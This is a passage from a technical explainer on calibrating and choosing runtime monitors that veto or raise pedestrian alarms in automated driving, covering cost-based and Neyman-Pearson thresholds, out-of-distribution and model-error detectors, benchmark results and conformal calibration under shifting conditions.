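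Real base rates vary at least as widely as those in the table. For *Evaluating the Associations between Forward Collision Warning Severity and Driving Context* (2022), Seaman, Gershon and colleagues had analysts judge more than 2,000 collision warnings from video. A crash was possible and imminent in four of 1,790 warnings in one car model and five of 243 in another. The second share is about nine times the first, but both are rough because there were so few events. In the trucks that Grove and colleagues studied, 97 to 98 per cent of alerts for stationary objects were false, often because of something overhead or beside a curve. For one maker, 31 per cent of automatic braking events preceded a real conflict, compared with 60 per cent for the other.

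The definition of a false alarm can matter more than any of this. Of the first maker's braking events, only 0.4 per cent were responses to an invalid object. Another 68 per cent were "advisory", meaning that the object was valid but the driver didn't need to take evasive action. Suppose that a monitor with the rates above vetted these events and flagged 90 per cent of those that count as false. If advisory events count, the veto is worthwhile as long as a miss is less than about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If they don't, a miss would have to be less than about 0.6 times as bad as a false alarm, which makes the veto indefensible.

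Betschinske and Peters find three definitions of necessary braking in the literature: braking that the user would expect, braking in a situation that some measure rates as critical, and braking without which a collision would have happened. They propose an automated version of the third for sorting recorded events, and want it to err only by labelling necessary braking as false. This bias is cautious for a manufacturer trying to show that false alarms are rare, but incautious for a developer trying to justify a veto, because it understates *H*, overstates *N* and makes the veto look better than it is.

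### Set a price or set a cap

Statisticians have two classical ways to choose between errors. One is to minimise expected cost, which is how Chow's rule sets the confidence a classifier needs before it answers. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*, the rule, which *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces to papers from 1957 and 1970, is:

reject *x* if 1 − maxᵧ P(*y* | *x*) > *c*

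Here P(*y* | *x*) is the probability that *y* is the correct answer for the input *x*. With two possible answers and *c* = 0.2, the classifier answers if the more likely answer has a probability above 0.8 and otherwise abstains. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the decision is the same whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

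For an emergency brake, a miss should carry a larger penalty than a false alarm. Suppose that the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 99 for a miss and 0.5 for a handover to a fallback, and let *p* be the probability that a person is in the road. The expected penalty is then 1 − *p* for braking and 99*p* for carrying on. The policy with the lowest expected penalty is to brake if *p* is above 50 per cent, carry on if it is below about 0.5 per cent, and hand over in between. Without a fallback, the car should brake whenever *p* exceeds 1 per cent.

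Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, extend the cost-based rule to unfamiliar inputs. Their optimal rule rejects an input when

*r*(*x*) + (*ε*₂ − *ε*₃)·[*π* ÷ (1 − *π*)]·*g*(*x*) > *ε*₁

The first term, *r*(*x*), is the expected loss from answering if the input is familiar, and *g*(*x*) is how much more probable the input is among OOD data than among familiar data. The penalties are *ε*₁ for rejecting a familiar input, *ε*₂ for answering on an OOD one and *ε*₃ for rejecting an OOD one. The rule also depends on *π*, the share of OOD inputs, so a designer who doesn't know *π* can't apply it. A single *ε*₁ suits a fallback better than a veto, because the penalty for a wrong veto depends on what the model had reported.

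Minimising cost takes everything relevant into account, which also makes it hard to do in practice. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has. Franc and colleagues add that the costs are hard to set because they are often measured in different physical units.

The other approach, named after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, needs no prices. The designer caps the more serious error and makes the other as small as possible within that limit. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), the example is cancer diagnosis, where telling a patient with cancer that they are healthy is the error to cap. For a veto, the designer would cap *r*ₕ, the share of true alarms cancelled, at some level *α*. The Neyman–Pearson lemma,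 which Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, apply to classifiers that can abstain, gives the best rule:

cancel the alarm if *L*(*x*) = p(*x* | real alarm) ÷ p(*x* | false alarm) < *t*

The threshold *t* is set so that *r*ₕ equals *α*, and no other rule with that *r*ₕ cancels more false alarms. This doesn't depend on the base rate, so the cap on *r*ₕ still holds if people become rarer on the road but look the same to the camera. That is an advantage for a manufacturer that can't predict where customers will drive.

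But capping one error does not limit the other. In a test on cancer data in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015), a method that capped one error cut it to 3.8 per cent, while the other rose to 76.1 per cent. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, Rava and Gang (2026) capped one error at 25 per cent on reoffending data, and the other came out well above that level. When they let the classifier leave some cases undecided, they could keep both errors below 25 per cent among the cases it decided. A car can use this approach only if it has a fallback for undecided cases. Rava and Gang also warn against pooling the two errors, as the selective risk in the previous section does. If hazards are rare, the pooled rate can be tiny even when the system misses a large share of them.

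Many people would prefer a cap on moral grounds, because a child's life and a driver's irritation have no common unit and nobody should trade one against the other. The usual reply is that any threshold implies such a trade, even if nobody has written it down. In the first section's example of 100 pedestrian reports, designers who choose the middle threshold over the higher one accept three more missed people to avoid four needless stops. If they are minimising expected cost, they must think, though few would say so aloud, that missing a person is less than one and a third times as bad as a false alarm.

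The mathematics supports the reply. Franc and colleagues prove that their cost-based rule and their capped rules share one family of optimal solutions, and *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) solves capped problems by converting them into priced ones. For the veto, the conversion takes one line. Minimising cost means cancelling an alarm when (*H* ÷ *N*) × *L*(*x*) × (cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm) is below 1, so a threshold *t* implies that:

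cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm = (*N* ÷ *H*) ÷ *t*

With *t* = 0.01 and one alarm in ten real, the threshold implies that a miss is as bad as 900 false alarms. Where nine in ten are real, the same threshold implies that a miss is only as bad as 11 false alarms. The cap's main practical advantage is that it doesn't depend on the base rate, but this also means that the implied value of a pedestrian's safety is lowest where the largest share of alarms are about real pedestrians.

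Capping one error rate at a conventional level can also leave the other too high. *A layman's note on a class of frequentist hypothesis testing problems* (2015) works through a standard test in which capping one error at 5 per cent leaves the other at 36 per cent. If the two errors are equally bad, the best threshold is the one with the lowest combined error rate, which is 0.32, compared with 0.41 under the cap. The 5 per cent cap would be optimal only if the capped error were about 3.6 times as bad as the other.

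The reply doesn't fully answer the moral objection, because it shows that designers commit themselves to a trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms, but not that the trade-off is acceptable or that they are the right people to set it. Someone might also hold that pedestrians have a right not to bear extra risk for other people's comfort, however many false alarms this prevents. On that view, a veto is acceptable only if it never cancels a true alarm. But the objection is weaker where needless braking causes rear-end collisions, because the trade-off is then partly between injuries.

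## Choose what the monitor should detect: unfamiliar input or the model's own errors

The break-even rule treats *r*ₕ and *r*ₙ as fixed, but both depend on the score the designers choose. The main detectors compute this score from the input image, the primary model's output, or the model's *activations*, which are the numbers its internal layers produce. In the formulas below, a higher score means a less familiar input.

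### How the main detectors compute a score

An *autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it. Its encoder *E* reduces the image to a short list of numbers, and its decoder *D* turns the list back into an image. Developers train both on the primary model's training images until the copies closely match the originals. During operation, the score is the average squared difference between the pixels of a new image and those of its copy:

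score(*x*) = ‖*x* − *D*(*E*(*x*))‖² ÷ number of pixels

SMIRK's monitor is an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds a copy from that list. The list can't hold every detail, so the copy tends to be good only if the image resembles the training images. The monitor responds to odd textures, shapes and lighting, but it may miss a strange object with plain surfaces, which is easy to rebuild. Because it doesn't use the primary model, it doesn't share that model's internal mistakes, but it also has no information about which familiar scenes the model gets wrong.

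A generative model can estimate how probable an image is under the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain why even a perfect estimate may not be the best detector. Suppose that familiar inputs are numbers scattered around 0 and unfamiliar ones are numbers scattered around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same low probability, although −2 is far more likely to be familiar. Given one number of each kind, picking the one the model rates less probable identifies the unfamiliar number 86 per cent of the time. Picking the larger number works 92 per cent of the time, but designers could choose that rule only if they knew where the unfamiliar inputs would lie.

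Output-based scores need no second network. The last layer of a classifier computes a number *z*ₖ, called a *logit*, for each class *k*, and the *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. One common score uses the maximum softmax probability, and another, called *energy*, uses the logits directly:

softmax score = 1 − maxₖ [exp(*z*ₖ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)]

energy = −log Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ)

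If an image's logits for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "background" are 6, 2 and 1, the largest probability is 0.976. A second image with logits of 2, −2 and −3 has the same largest probability, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Its energy is higher, at −2.02 compared with −6.02, which marks it as less familiar. Both scores respond to weak or divided evidence for the known classes, but neither can detect a confident mistake. Both are computed from the output they are supposed to check, so they share all of the primary model's weaknesses.

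Li and colleagues add that a network can be uncertain about an input's label even when the input is familiar, as with the many ImageNet photographs that show several labelled objects. On these images, output-based scores had an AUROC of only about 60 per cent. *AUROC* is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of the familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60 per cent of the unfamiliar ones.

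The *Mahalanobis distance* uses activations. Developers pass the training images through the primary model, record the activations of one layer, and compute their average *μ*ₖ for each class. They also compute a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the activations usually vary and which of them vary together. For a new input with activations *z*, the score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for the usual variation:

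score(*x*) = minₖ (*z* − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*ₖ)

Suppose one activation has a standard deviation of 1 and another, independent of it, has a standard deviation of 10. A deviation of 5 in the first activation adds 25 to the score, while the same deviation in the second adds only 0.25.

A *nearest-neighbour* score is the distance from a new input's activations to, say, the fifth-closest set of activations stored from the training images. It doesn't assume that each class forms a single cloud around its average, so it suits a class with several distinct clusters, such as pedestrians seen from the front and from the side. However, the monitor has to store and search a long list of activations.

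Both distances can flag an input on which the model is confident if the activations are unusual, but they can't detect a difference that the model never learned to represent. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The activations for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 54 per cent. They also found that irrelevant activations mask useful ones. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average, but these directions differed from one kind of unfamiliar image to another.

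A *box monitor* also uses activations, but records only their ranges. For each class, developers record the smallest and largest value of every activation over the training images, and these ranges define a multidimensional box. Some versions first divide a class into clusters and give each its own, tighter box. The monitor flags an input if any activation falls outside the permitted range. This is fast and, in the basic version, needs no threshold, but it misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. If two activations were always both high or both low in training, an input with one high and one low still falls inside the box. Like the distances, a box monitor also misses whatever the primary model's activations don't capture.

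### Three possible targets

None of these scores is defined by whether the primary model is right. A night drive is outside the ODD of a daylight system, while a child in costume at noon is inside it but unfamiliar. A man half hidden behind a van at noon is familiar and inside the ODD, yet the network may well miss him.

Dario and colleagues assign a type of monitor to each case. ODD monitors check explicit rules, often with other sensors, so engineers can verify and certify them. In their scheme, OOD monitors may examine only the input. They count any monitor that reads the model's activations or output as a model-error detector, because an odd activation might come from an unfamiliar image or from the model misreading a familiar one. Most published "OOD detectors" would therefore be reclassified as model-error detectors, including all those above except the autoencoder and the generative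 model.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* instead treats OOD detection and model-error detection as two ways of testing a monitor, both of which can be applied to the same monitor. This view is more useful for a designer, because access to the model's activations doesn't make a monitor good at finding the model's errors. Zimmermann and colleagues tested OOD methods that used a detector's activations, and the methods' AUROC for identifying images with missed people was only 52.5 to 54.3 per cent.

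In the earlier notation, the *scope* of a primary model *f* is the set of inputs on which it is correct:

scope of *f* = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}

A perfect model-error monitor flags everything outside this set. The set is specific to one network and changes when developers retrain that network. The set of familiar inputs doesn't depend on *f*, but its boundary is vague. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* illustrates this with photographs at four levels of brightness. A network classified 93.7 per cent of the originals correctly, then 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 per cent as the images became brighter. These figures don't establish the brightness at which the images stop being familiar.

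The previous section gives another reason to target errors, because the best veto compares an image's probability among real alarms with its probability among false ones, rather than measuring how familiar the image is. An alarm arrangement needs a different score that separates missed people from empty roads. Detecting model errors is therefore two tasks, and a monitor that is excellent at spotting false reports may be useless for finding people the model missed.

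### How many errors a perfect OOD detector misses

Joris Guérin and colleagues measured the gap between the two targets in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (posted in 2022, published in 2023). They used three collections of small images, two of everyday things and one of house numbers, and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three had changed conditions (brighter, blurred or pixelated images), and three had *adversarial* changes, small alterations calculated to make a network fail. Testing two network architectures on the resulting 27 OOD datasets gave 54 test cases.

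They first used the known origin of every image to simulate a perfect OOD detector, then measured its *recall*, the share of the network's errors that it rejected. For new classes, the median recall was below 0.93, so in at least half the cases more than 7 per cent of the errors got through. Recall was lower still for changed conditions and adversarial images. *Precision*, the share of rejected images on which the network was actually wrong, was 1 for new classes, because the network had no correct label for them. Precision was considerably lower for the other OOD sets, because the network still classified many of the altered images correctly.

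The errors that got through were mistakes on familiar images, so the recall depends on how common unfamiliar ones are. Suppose that a share *q* of the inputs belongs to new classes, which the network always gets wrong, and that it errs on a share *e* of the rest. The perfect detector's recall is then:

recall = *q* ÷ [*q* + (1 − *q*)·*e*]

When *e* is 7.5 per cent, recall is 0.93 if half the inputs are new, but only 0.12 if one in 100 is new, with the same network and the same perfect detector. New kinds of object are probably much rarer on a road than in these tests, so 0.93 is optimistic for a car.

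Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors: the Mahalanobis distance, a box monitor, maximum softmax probability, energy, and the last two again with ReAct, which caps unusually large activations. The ranking changed with the target. The box monitor clearly had the highest recall for model errors but had no clear lead in finding OOD images. ReAct's benefit was also clearer for model errors. A developer who chose a monitor by its OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one. The experiment covered only the classification of small images. For monitors that need a threshold, the researchers used the one that best balanced recall and precision, which a designer can't know in advance.

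The experiment also suggested that developers could easily improve a box monitor by fitting it only to training images that the network classifies correctly. They normally fit it to all the training images. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and their activations were often outliers that stretched the boxes. Leaving such images out raised the box monitor's mean recall from 0.75 to 0.77, while its precision stayed at 0.68. The gain was small but statistically significant across the 54 cases.

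### Training a monitor on the model's failures

A more direct approach is to train the monitor on examples of the model's errors. Zimmermann and colleagues did this in March 2026 with *knowledge-guided failure prediction*, the monitor that raised the share of people found in accepted images from 64.3 to 84.5 per cent. They labelled a training image unsafe if the detector, YOLOv8, missed anyone in it, and safe otherwise.

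Their monitor compares two descriptions of each image. One is YOLOv8's activations at three scales, suited to small, medium and large objects. The other comes from DINO, a large vision network that learned from unlabelled images. Two encoders turn the descriptions into lists of 64 numbers, and the monitor computes the cosine of the angle between the lists. Training makes the angle small for safe images and large for unsafe ones. Two random lists of 64 numbers are usually almost perpendicular, so the monitor will probably flag a strange input if it makes either description meaningless.

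In the paper's comparisons, classifiers trained on the failure labels reached 69.1 per cent with DINO's output alone. The full design still reached 83.7 per cent when an ordinary classifier replaced the angle, so most of the improvement came from using the failure labels together with the detector's own activations. Over all thresholds, the monitor had an AUROC of 92.9 per cent for separating unsafe images from safe ones.

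The advantage was much smaller on unfamiliar images. In rain, snow and fog, the monitor raised the share of people found from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. Averaged over six unusual domains, which included this weather as well as sketches, paintings and tattoos, the share rose from 29.1 to 34.2 per cent, compared with 32.8 per cent for a nearest-neighbour score. (The paper's conclusion gives 85 per cent for new domains too, but its own results contradict this.)

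The design has other drawbacks for a car. A flag means that the detector probably missed someone, but it doesn't show where. That may be enough to slow down or hand over control, but vetoing a pedestrian report requires evidence that the particular report is false. The 5 per cent rejection rate applies only to images in which the detector found everyone, so the monitor would pass a larger share of all images to a fallback. It also has to run two large networks on every image, and Zimmermann and colleagues left the resulting delay for future work.

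### The case for OOD detection

Zimmermann and colleagues had plenty of failures to learn from, because they had 64,115 labelled images for training and calibration and a detector that missed more than a third of the people in its test images. A good pedestrian detector for a car would produce far fewer failures, and nobody can collect its failures in conditions it has never encountered. An OOD detector needs only familiar data, which the developers already have.

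Checking for unfamiliar input also works well against gross corruption. In the runway experiment, a simple check of brightness and similar properties rejected every image with the heaviest simulated noise, while a box monitor caught only about 6 per cent of the network's errors on those images. Dario and colleagues attribute the difference to the box monitor's reliance on the network's activations, because whatever disturbs the network disturbs them too. They recommend filtering out clearly abnormal input first and using the model-error monitor on what remains.

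OOD methods can do better than a monitor trained on failures when the unfamiliar images are also the difficult ones. In the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, two OOD methods raised the share of people found in sketches from 24.9 per cent to 32.7 and 34.1 per cent, while the monitor trained on failures reached 29.5 per cent. A car does not need to interpret sketches, but a new type of sensor fault or a freak dust storm might also be both unfamiliar and difficult.

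Training the monitor on artificial failures is a compromise. In *SAFE*, Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to distinguish the object detector's activations on ordinary training images from its activations on copies with adversarial noise. This requires no real failures and no change to the detector, but the monitor may learn to recognise the noise better than it recognises ordinary mistakes.

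An OOD detector that is poor at finding individual errors can still be useful to a manufacturer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes using OOD detectors to find gradual shifts across many inputs, which can then prompt developers to retrain the model and revise the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough. A wrong rejection in this role takes up some of an engineer's time but does not affect the brakes.

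### What the object-detection benchmark measures

In the usual benchmark for OOD detection in object detectors, researchers train a detector on one image collection and run it on others chosen to contain none of the training classes. The latest results are in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026), published in November. The AUROC figures below are for unfamiliar images from COCO.

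| Method | Trained on everyday photographs | Trained on street scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 83.2% | 75.9% |
| Energy | 83.6% | 77.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 58.0% | 88.1% |
| Nearest neighbour | 84.7% | 90.1% |
| SAFE | 78.6% | 92.0% |
| PLUM (the new method) | 91.5% | 95.1% |

PLUM is a Mahalanobis distance with two changes. It uses activations from before the layers that specialise in the known classes, and it compares each box (the rectangle that a detector draws around an object) only with familiar boxes of similar size, treating boxes that touch the edge of the image separately. For the detector trained on everyday photographs, using the earlier layer alone raised AUROC by an average of 15.7 points across two sources of unfamiliar images, and comparing boxes by size and position alone raised it by 6.5. Both changes together raised it by 34.5.

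The comparison by size matters especially for a veto, because even if *r*ₕ averages 5 per cent, it could be much higher for the people the car most needs to notice early. Lee and colleagues found that a single threshold meant to reject 5 per cent of familiar boxes rejected almost none in some groups of street-scene boxes and 36.6 per cent in another. Small boxes and those at the edge of the image were the main problem. A distant pedestrian produces a small box, and a child stepping in from the side produces one at the edge. With PLUM, the highest rate in any group was 5.8 per cent.

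High scores on this benchmark can still be misleading because the familiar and unfamiliar objects come from different collections, so a monitor may partly be detecting a style of photography. Lee and colleagues tested this with boxes that contained no object. PLUM still separated the two collections with an AUROC of 73.5 per cent in one of the four pairings, but stayed within six points of guessing in the other three.

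*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports a worse problem for pedestrian detection. Some of the supposedly unfamiliar images contain people, a class the detectors know. The benchmark counts every box in those images as unfamiliar, so a monitor's score drops when it accepts a correctly detected person.

The benchmark also excludes every object for which the detector draws no box. In one set, the detector drew no boxes in 59 per cent of the images. After removing the overlapping classes, Montoya and colleagues found that the monitors identified about 14 per cent of the labelled unknown objects that were similar to the known classes, such as a zebra for a detector trained to recognise horses. For the most dissimilar objects, the share was about 3 per cent for output-based scores and 9 per cent for activation-based ones. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold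 would give the monitors more boxes to assess. As it stands, the benchmark is relevant to a veto, which acts only on reported objects, but provides little evidence about an alarm arrangement.

### Foundation models as monitors

A *foundation model* is a large network trained on very broad data for many uses, and it may recognise things absent from the primary model's training set. In *SAM3-O2D2*, Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt (2026) use one to check a detector's reports. If the detector reports a cow, their monitor prompts SAM3, a model that finds objects from a text description, to locate any cows in the image. The monitor accepts the report if SAM3 finds a cow in roughly the same place with enough confidence, and otherwise flags it. In their example, the detector mistakes an elephant for a cow, and the monitor flags the report because SAM3 finds no cow there.

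A veto should depend on whether the detector's report is true, and this method comes close to checking that. SAM3 might well recognise the child in the carnival costume as a person, and the car would then brake, even if the child looked very different from the primary model's training images. The method needs no retraining for a new detector, and it outperformed earlier methods that need no task-specific training. But it checks only what the detector reports, so it can't find a pedestrian the detector missed. Using SAM3 to look for people in every image would remove that limit, but the monitor would then be a second pedestrian detector, and redundant networks tend to make correlated errors.

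Görnhardt and colleagues also warn that their best setting for the overlap between the two boxes may not carry over to other tests, because familiar and unfamiliar objects never appear in the same image in the benchmark. On a street, a person may stand next to a traffic cone that the detector has labelled as a person. If the monitor accepts a slight overlap, it could take the real person as confirmation of the false detection.

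Larger models reduce the problem of missing distinctions only slowly. Li and colleagues tested networks up to the largest version of DINOv2, which was pretrained on internet-scale data. To estimate the best that any score could achieve, they trained a classifier on the activations for both familiar and unfamiliar images. For images similar to the known classes, this classifier fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC.

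Models that combine vision with language can also describe things that aren't there. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.5-preview and LLaVA, all now well behind the best models, and found that their answers could vary between runs. It argues that detecting such hallucinations during operation is not enough to make a perception system trustworthy.

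Other recent monitors check what a system plans to do. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) uses language models to judge whether a driving model's stated reasoning matches its planned path. The judges' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect monitor, ranged from 0.56 to 0.62 with only the path's raw coordinates. The scores rose to 0.65–0.82 when the judges also received the path's position relative to the lanes, so the form of the evidence mattered as well as the choice of judge.

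This kind of task may not require an outside model. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, monitored a robot-control model with probes, small classifiers that read its activations. The probes matched or beat monitors based on vision-language models at detecting failed tasks, with much less computation. But the monitor then depends again on the model it checks, since a probe can use only what that model's activations contain.

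## Set the threshold, for one image and over a sequence

Whichever score the designers choose, it needs a threshold before it can affect the car. Researchers usually pick the one at which 95 per cent of familiar inputs pass, the rule that let most unfamiliar images through in the tests by Li and colleagues. (The same percentage can also mean something else. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of learned controllers, the threshold is the one that catches 95 per cent of anomalies.)

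The usual rule has a worse fault for a veto, because it lets the monitor flag 5 per cent of familiar inputs no matter what they show. Suppose developers set the threshold on 10,000 familiar images. In 200 of them the camera network correctly reports a person, and the rest show empty road. The monitor will flag 500 images, which could include none of the 200 with a person, ten of them or all of them. All three outcomes satisfy the rule, but *r*ₕ would be 0, 5 or 100 per cent. Even an *r*ₕ of 5 per cent would raise the car's misses in the running example from 2 to 6.9 per cent.

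Optimising the threshold helps only if developers optimise the right quantity. Dang and colleagues compared the 95 per cent rule with a threshold that maximised the geometric mean of the share of wrong outputs rejected and the share of correct outputs accepted. Across 216 combinations of monitor and threat, the optimised threshold generally balanced the two better. But this measure weights both shares equally, and the designer of a veto has no reason to do that. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) proposed setting the threshold with misclassified familiar images as stand-ins for unfamiliar ones. In every test, the resulting threshold was stricter than the best one. A stricter veto cancels more alarms about real people, so it would be cautious only if rejecting an image were always safe.

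### Calibrate on detected hazards

Developers can instead measure *r*ₕ directly. They take labelled images that neither network has trained on and keep those in which the primary model correctly reports a person. They compute each image's OOD score and set the threshold so that only the permitted share of scores lies above it. They leave out images of empty roads and images in which the model missed a person, because a veto can't create a new missed hazard in either.

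*Conformal calibration* is a version of this procedure with a guarantee. With *n* calibration scores and a permitted rate *ε*, the rule is:

threshold = the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *ε*)⌉-th smallest score

The brackets mean rounding up. For *n* = 999 and *ε* = 1 per cent, the threshold is the 990th smallest score. If the next person the model detects comes from the same source as the 999 in the calibration set, then, leaving ties aside, that person's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The monitor flags the image only if the score is in the top ten places, so the chance of a flag is 1 per cent.

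The argument requires the new case to be *exchangeable* with the calibration data, meaning that every ordering of the combined cases is equally probable. The score doesn't have to be good. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, showed this with a system that warns when a robot is about to fail to pick up an object. When they replaced its score with random numbers, the share of missed failures stayed within the limit, but the system also gave warnings on about 90 to 95 per cent of successful attempts. A veto with a random score and a 1 per cent cap would cancel 1 per cent of true alarms and 1 per cent of false ones, because calibration fixes *r*ₕ but *r*ₙ depends on the quality of the score.

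*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) applies this rule in reverse to two public detectors, which raise an alarm when their confidence is high enough. At the conventional threshold of 0.5, one missed 17.3 per cent of images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4 per cent. Sandireddy calibrated each threshold on half of the fire and smoke images and tested it on the other half, over 200 random splits. With a permitted miss rate of 5 per cent, the average miss rate was just under 5 per cent and the false alarm rate was between 1.2 and 3 per cent. With a permitted miss rate of 1 per cent, the false alarm rate rose to between 6.7 and 21.9 per cent. In some of the hardest images the detector found nothing, so no useful threshold could recover them.

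The method needs few examples, but *n* must be at least 1/*ε* − 1, which is 19 for a 5 per cent rate and 99 for 1 per cent. With fewer, no calibration score is high enough, so the monitor cannot cancel anything. Luo and colleagues found that about 30 dangerous examples were enough for a useful system with a 5 per cent rate. They also built a driver-warning system that predicts when another car will come too close, and calibrated it on 50 to 70 dangerous situations from recorded driving. The rate of missed warnings stayed within the limit, and on one dataset the system gave a warning in well under 1 per cent of safe situations.

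Thirty examples are too few to show that one particular threshold misses less than 5 per cent of hazards, because a system that misses 5 per cent would still catch all 30 about a fifth of the time. They can be enough for the conformal guarantee, which is weaker because it averages over all the calibration sets that the developers might have drawn. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, explain that the true rate for any one set follows a Beta distribution. For *n* = 999 and *ε* = 1 per cent, this is Beta(10, 990), which has an average of 1 per cent. The true rate is above 1 per cent for nearly half of all calibration sets, and above about 1.6 per cent for one in 20.

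A manufacturer has only one calibration set and would install the resulting threshold in every car. It can gain more certainty by choosing a higher threshold. With 999 scores, taking the 995th smallest instead of the 990th gives at least 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no more than 1 per cent. Requiring this confidence lowers *r*ₙ and raises the minimum number of examples from 99 to 299.

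Luo and colleagues add that the guarantee applies to each hazard separately, so failures may still come in clusters. Clustering doesn't matter to a driver who faces one such emergency in a lifetime, but a company with a large fleet could see many cars fail on the same day.

### When conditions change

Exchangeability is least plausible in unfamiliar conditions, when the monitor matters most. Suppose that the scores of correctly detected people in daylight follow a bell curve, so that a 1 per cent cap on cancelled true alarms puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average. If fog then raises every score by one standard deviation, the veto cancels 9 per cent of true alarms, and if fog raises them by two, it cancels 37 per cent. An OOD detector is designed to raise its scores in unfamiliar fog, even for people whom the camera network still detects.

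Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, give some evidence of how far the rates can drift. They calibrated a monitor on 10 or 50 successful runs of robot tasks such as stacking blocks and folding a rope, and set the permitted false alarm rate at values from 1 to 10 per cent. In tests that also included altered conditions, such as blocks of a different size, the monitor with a threshold of the kind their proof covers flagged 16 per cent of successful runs. Some of the excess may have arisen because they also trained part of the monitor on the calibration runs, which breaks an assumption of the proof.

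*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that the guarantee doesn't strictly hold in use, because worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in the operator's behaviour all shift the data. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) points out that tasks a robot has never seen can't be used for calibration. The review in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) reports that mathematicians have extended the theory to many kinds of non-exchangeable data, but with a weaker guarantee.

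If developers know how conditions will differ from those in the calibration set, they can reweight the calibration scores. If a tenth of the calibration images were foggy but half of the hazards on a winter route will be, each foggy score should count five times and each of the others about 0.56 times when computing the 99th percentile. Reweighting can't help if the calibration set contains no foggy images. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) estimates such weights during operation from incoming inputs, and raises an alarm if the shift is too extreme for reweighting to work.

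Tuning the threshold on guesses about unknown threats doesn't seem to help much either. Dang and colleagues got the best thresholds by tuning them on examples of the threat that the monitor would face. When they used eight other threats instead, the results were no better than with familiar data alone, and worse on one of two measures. The other threats were too varied and spread the scores of both correct and incorrect outputs too widely.

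*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) updates the threshold during operation instead. A person labels every input that the monitor flags and a random sample of those it accepts, and the system adjusts the threshold to keep the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts below a limit such as 5 per cent. When the kind of unfamiliar input changed, the monitor exceeded the limit only temporarily. A car can't wait for a label before it brakes, but a manufacturer could label recorded encounters afterwards and send out new thresholds, though this wouldn't help people harmed before the update. For a veto, the system would have to control *r*ₕ rather than the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted.

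### Separate thresholds for separate groups

Even without a shift in the data, an average can hide poor results on a dangerous group, as it did with small boxes in the street scenes that Lee and colleagues studied. Sandireddy's calibrated detectors met their overall target of finding 95 per cent of fire and smoke images, but they found only 91 to 92 per cent of images with smoke alone, which is often the first sign of a fire. Images with both fire and smoke were easy to detect and raised the overall rate.

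Suppose that 99 of the 999 people in a car's calibration set are far away. If the threshold is the 990th-lowest score, nine people score above it. If all nine are distant, the veto cancels roughly 9 per cent of alarms about distant people and hardly any about nearer people.

The remedy is to divide the cases into groups and calibrate each group separately, a method called *Mondrian* conformal prediction. Luo and colleagues use it to treat dangerous situations as their own group, and developers can divide hazards further by distance, box size or time of day. The formula is the same, except that *n* is now the number of cases in the group. For the 99 distant people and a 1 per cent cap, the threshold is the 99th smallest score, which is the largest. A single odd image would then set the threshold for all distant people, so in practice each group needs several hundred examples.

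The permitted rate can differ between groups too. If the monitor wrongly cancels an alarm about a person 80 metres away, later frames may still correct the mistake, but at 20 metres there is no time. Designers could therefore permit a rate of 1 per cent at long range and 0.1 per cent at medium range, and forbid vetoes close to the car. The 0.1 per cent cap would need at least 999 examples. The car must also be able to recognise each group. It can measure distance by radar, but it can't assign the costumed child to a group for unusual clothing unless somebody has thought of that group and collected examples.

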